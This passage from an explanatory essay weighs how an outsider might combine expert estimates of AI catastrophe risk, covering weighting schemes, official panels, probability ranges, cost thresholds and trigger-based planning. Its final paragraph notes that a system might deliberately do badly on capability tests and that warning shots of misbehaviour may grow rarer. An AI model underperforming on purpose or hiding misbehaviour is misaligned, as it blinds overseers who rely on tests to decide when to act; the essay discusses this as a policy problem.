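Weighting by performance might not shift the overall estimate in any particular direction, because in the 2022 tournament accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relationship to estimates of long-run risk. But the estimate could still depend heavily on which questions the analysts chose. In one of Cooke's studies, on ice sheets, seven of the 20 experts received all the weight or none of it depending on which test questions the calculation used. If one such expert put the probability of catastrophe at 0.4% and another at 12%, the panel's estimate would swing between the two.

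### Asking different people about each step

The table also suggests asking different experts about different claims and multiplying their answers. Hanea and Nane similarly recommend a separate panel and separate test questions for each sub-discipline when a question spans several. This uses what each group knows, and an adviser who does badly on one claim keeps some influence on the others.

But the outsider still has to decide who counts as an expert, now separately for each claim. Carlsmith gives claim 3 a credence of 40%. If an outsider accepted all his other figures but took this one from an alignment researcher who said 80%, the overall probability would be about 10%. With a sceptical builder who said 10%, it would be 1.3%. The specialists also have to assume that the earlier claims are true, which many would find unnatural. A security specialist who thinks advanced AI is decades away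 may have given little thought to containing it. Claim 6 remains a moral question, so there is no obvious specialist to ask.

### How official panels chose their experts

Governments have had to decide who counts when they set up scientific panels on AI.

- **The International AI Safety Report**, which Bengio chairs, has an advisory panel with members nominated by some 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.
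- **The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has 40 members. They applied or were nominated through an open call, the Secretary-General recommended a list, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The rules limit how many can share a nationality or an affiliation.
- **The EU AI Act's scientific panel** consists of experts whom the European Commission selects for their knowledge of AI and their independence from AI companies. Its tasks include alerting the EU's AI Office to serious risks from particular models.

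These rules protect against some of the biases that Goldman worried about, especially financial interests and dependence on a single community. But excluding company staff also excludes the people who have seen unpublished test results. Balancing nationalities doesn't ensure a balance of opinions about AI, and none of the three bodies chooses members by testing their judgement as Cooke does.

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, gave no probability for loss of control. It said some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The founding rules of the other two bodies don't call for a probability. The UN's climate panel does attach numbers to its terms, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, but it has much better evidence to base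 them on.

### Holding a range

An outsider could follow the International AI Safety Report in not choosing a single figure, and say "somewhere between 2% and 12%" instead of 7.1% or 5.2%. A range reflects the evidence more accurately and doesn't require a formula for combining the two groups.

The range still depends on who counts as an expert, since including a group at 30% would widen it. But including every possible opinion would make the range useless, because 0 to 100% stays 0 to 100% even after strong evidence. Evidence that doubles the odds would, by contrast, move a range of 2.13%–12% to about 4%–21%.

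A range is also not enough for some decisions. You don't need to know which figure is right if they all support the same choice, but if some support acting and others don't, you need more than the range to decide.

### When the number matters

Suppose that a safety measure would halve the probability of catastrophe. Whether it is worth its cost depends on a threshold:

threshold probability = cost of the measure ÷ (loss from the catastrophe × share of the risk removed)

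If the measure costs 0.1% of what a catastrophe would cost, the threshold is 0.1% ÷ 0.5, or 0.2%. Superforecasters and AI experts both give estimates far above that, so both groups should support the measure.

| Cost of halving the risk, as a share of the loss | Threshold | Superforecasters (2.13%) | AI experts (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | Support | Support |
| 1% | 2% | Just support | Support |
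| 5% | 10% | Oppose | Support |
| 7% | 14% | Oppose | Oppose |

The disagreement between the groups therefore matters only for measures that cost between about 1% and 6% of the loss. Within that band, the choice of who counts as an expert can determine whether a measure is worth taking. At a threshold of 10%, an outsider who combined the two groups would oppose the measure with either formula. If the outsider also included the group at 30%, the plain average would be 14.7%, which is above the threshold, but the geometric mean would be 9.8%, which is just below it.

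People who replied to Garfinkel disagreed about how often decisions are this sensitive. Ngo thinks they seldom are. Suppose that most researchers give Yudkowsky's main claims a 10% chance of being right and he gives them 90%. If you halve his figure to correct for overconfidence, then give him 30% of the weight and everyone else 70%, your credence is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%. That is only about twice the 10% you would have if you ignored him, and Ngo thinks a factor of two rarely changes whether a project deserves funding in a field as uncertain as alignment.

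Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replies that people's views on what is worth doing can differ by much more than that. Work to prevent extinction from pandemics achieves nothing if AI kills everyone anyway. At the 99.99% probability of doom that Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, that work would be worth one ten-thousandth as much as if AI posed no danger. At any probability below 50%, it would keep more than half its value.

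Shah is right about someone who defers to Yudkowsky completely. But someone who gave Yudkowsky's 99.99% a weight of 30%, and gave 70% to people who said 10%, would have an average of 37%. Pandemic work would then be worth about 30% less than if they had ignored Yudkowsky. At least with the plain average, partial deference therefore changes the value of that work much less than complete deference does. With the geometric mean of odds, the same weights give 77%, so one extremely confident adviser has much more influence.

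The threshold also depends on the size of the loss, and some people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent. If that made the loss 100 times larger, the threshold for a measure that cost 5% of the original loss would fall from 10% to 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational, because the reward is infinite. They point out that a large enough loss would always make existential risk everyone's top priority. So someone who accepts the superforecasters' probability might still support drastic measures because of a moral view about how much future lives count.

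The formula also works only if people agree about what the measure does. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, no probability of catastrophe is high enough for the formula to justify restrictions.

### Policies that don't depend on the number

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that fit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. A reader of their essay replied that the risk could also turn out to be high, so governments should make sure that their policies help in that case too.

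An example with invented figures shows why this matters. A cheap measure costs 0.1% of the loss from a catastrophe and halves the risk. A drastic one costs 5% of that loss and cuts the risk by 90%. For each policy, the table gives the cost plus the remaining expected loss, as a share of the loss from a catastrophe.

| Policy | If the risk is 2.13% | If it is 12% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
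| Do nothing | 2.1% | 12% | 30% |
| Cheap measure | 1.2% | 6.1% | 15.1% |
| Drastic measure | 5.2% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The cheap measure is better than doing nothing in every column, so it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. It is also the best policy at 2.13% and, narrowly, at 12%. But if the risk is 30%, it is nearly twice as bad as the drastic measure. A government that considers only policies that would be worthwhile at negligible risk will never choose the drastic measure, even if it is needed. A government that cares only about the worst case will choose it and waste a great deal if the risk is low. The reader's reply doesn't settle which mistake is worse, but it shows that a policy can be helpful at any level of risk without being good enough at every level.

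Ngo's *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* offers another way to avoid settling on a number, which is to work out a plan under each worldview and then combine the plans instead of the probabilities. You can picture this as a parliament in which each worldview has votes in proportion to how much you trust it. Yudkowsky's supporters and the sceptics may care most about different decisions, so a compromise can give each side much of what it wants. Averaging their probabilities could produce a plan that neither side would recommend.

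A commenter on Ngo's post objects that this treats worldviews as black boxes. The commenter argues that most worldviews make strong claims about only a few things, so it is better to find exactly where two of them conflict and investigate that. Ngo agrees that this is better when there is time. Shah had also pointed out, in the exchange over Garfinkel's post, that the weights still matter, because cutting a worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of your resources.

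A government could also prepare for high risk without paying for it yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND publication drafted mainly by language models under human direction, is about when advanced AI will arrive, but its approach applies here too. It notes that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable one is. It recommends that governments plan for several AI futures and decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks without help, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

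Setting triggers like these requires less agreement than settling on a probability, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree on what would change the plan. Triggers work only if the warning is visible and comes early enough. A measure of ability can provide such a warning, unless a system deliberately does badly on the test. A trigger based on misbehaviour is riskier, because warning shots may become rarer as systems improve.
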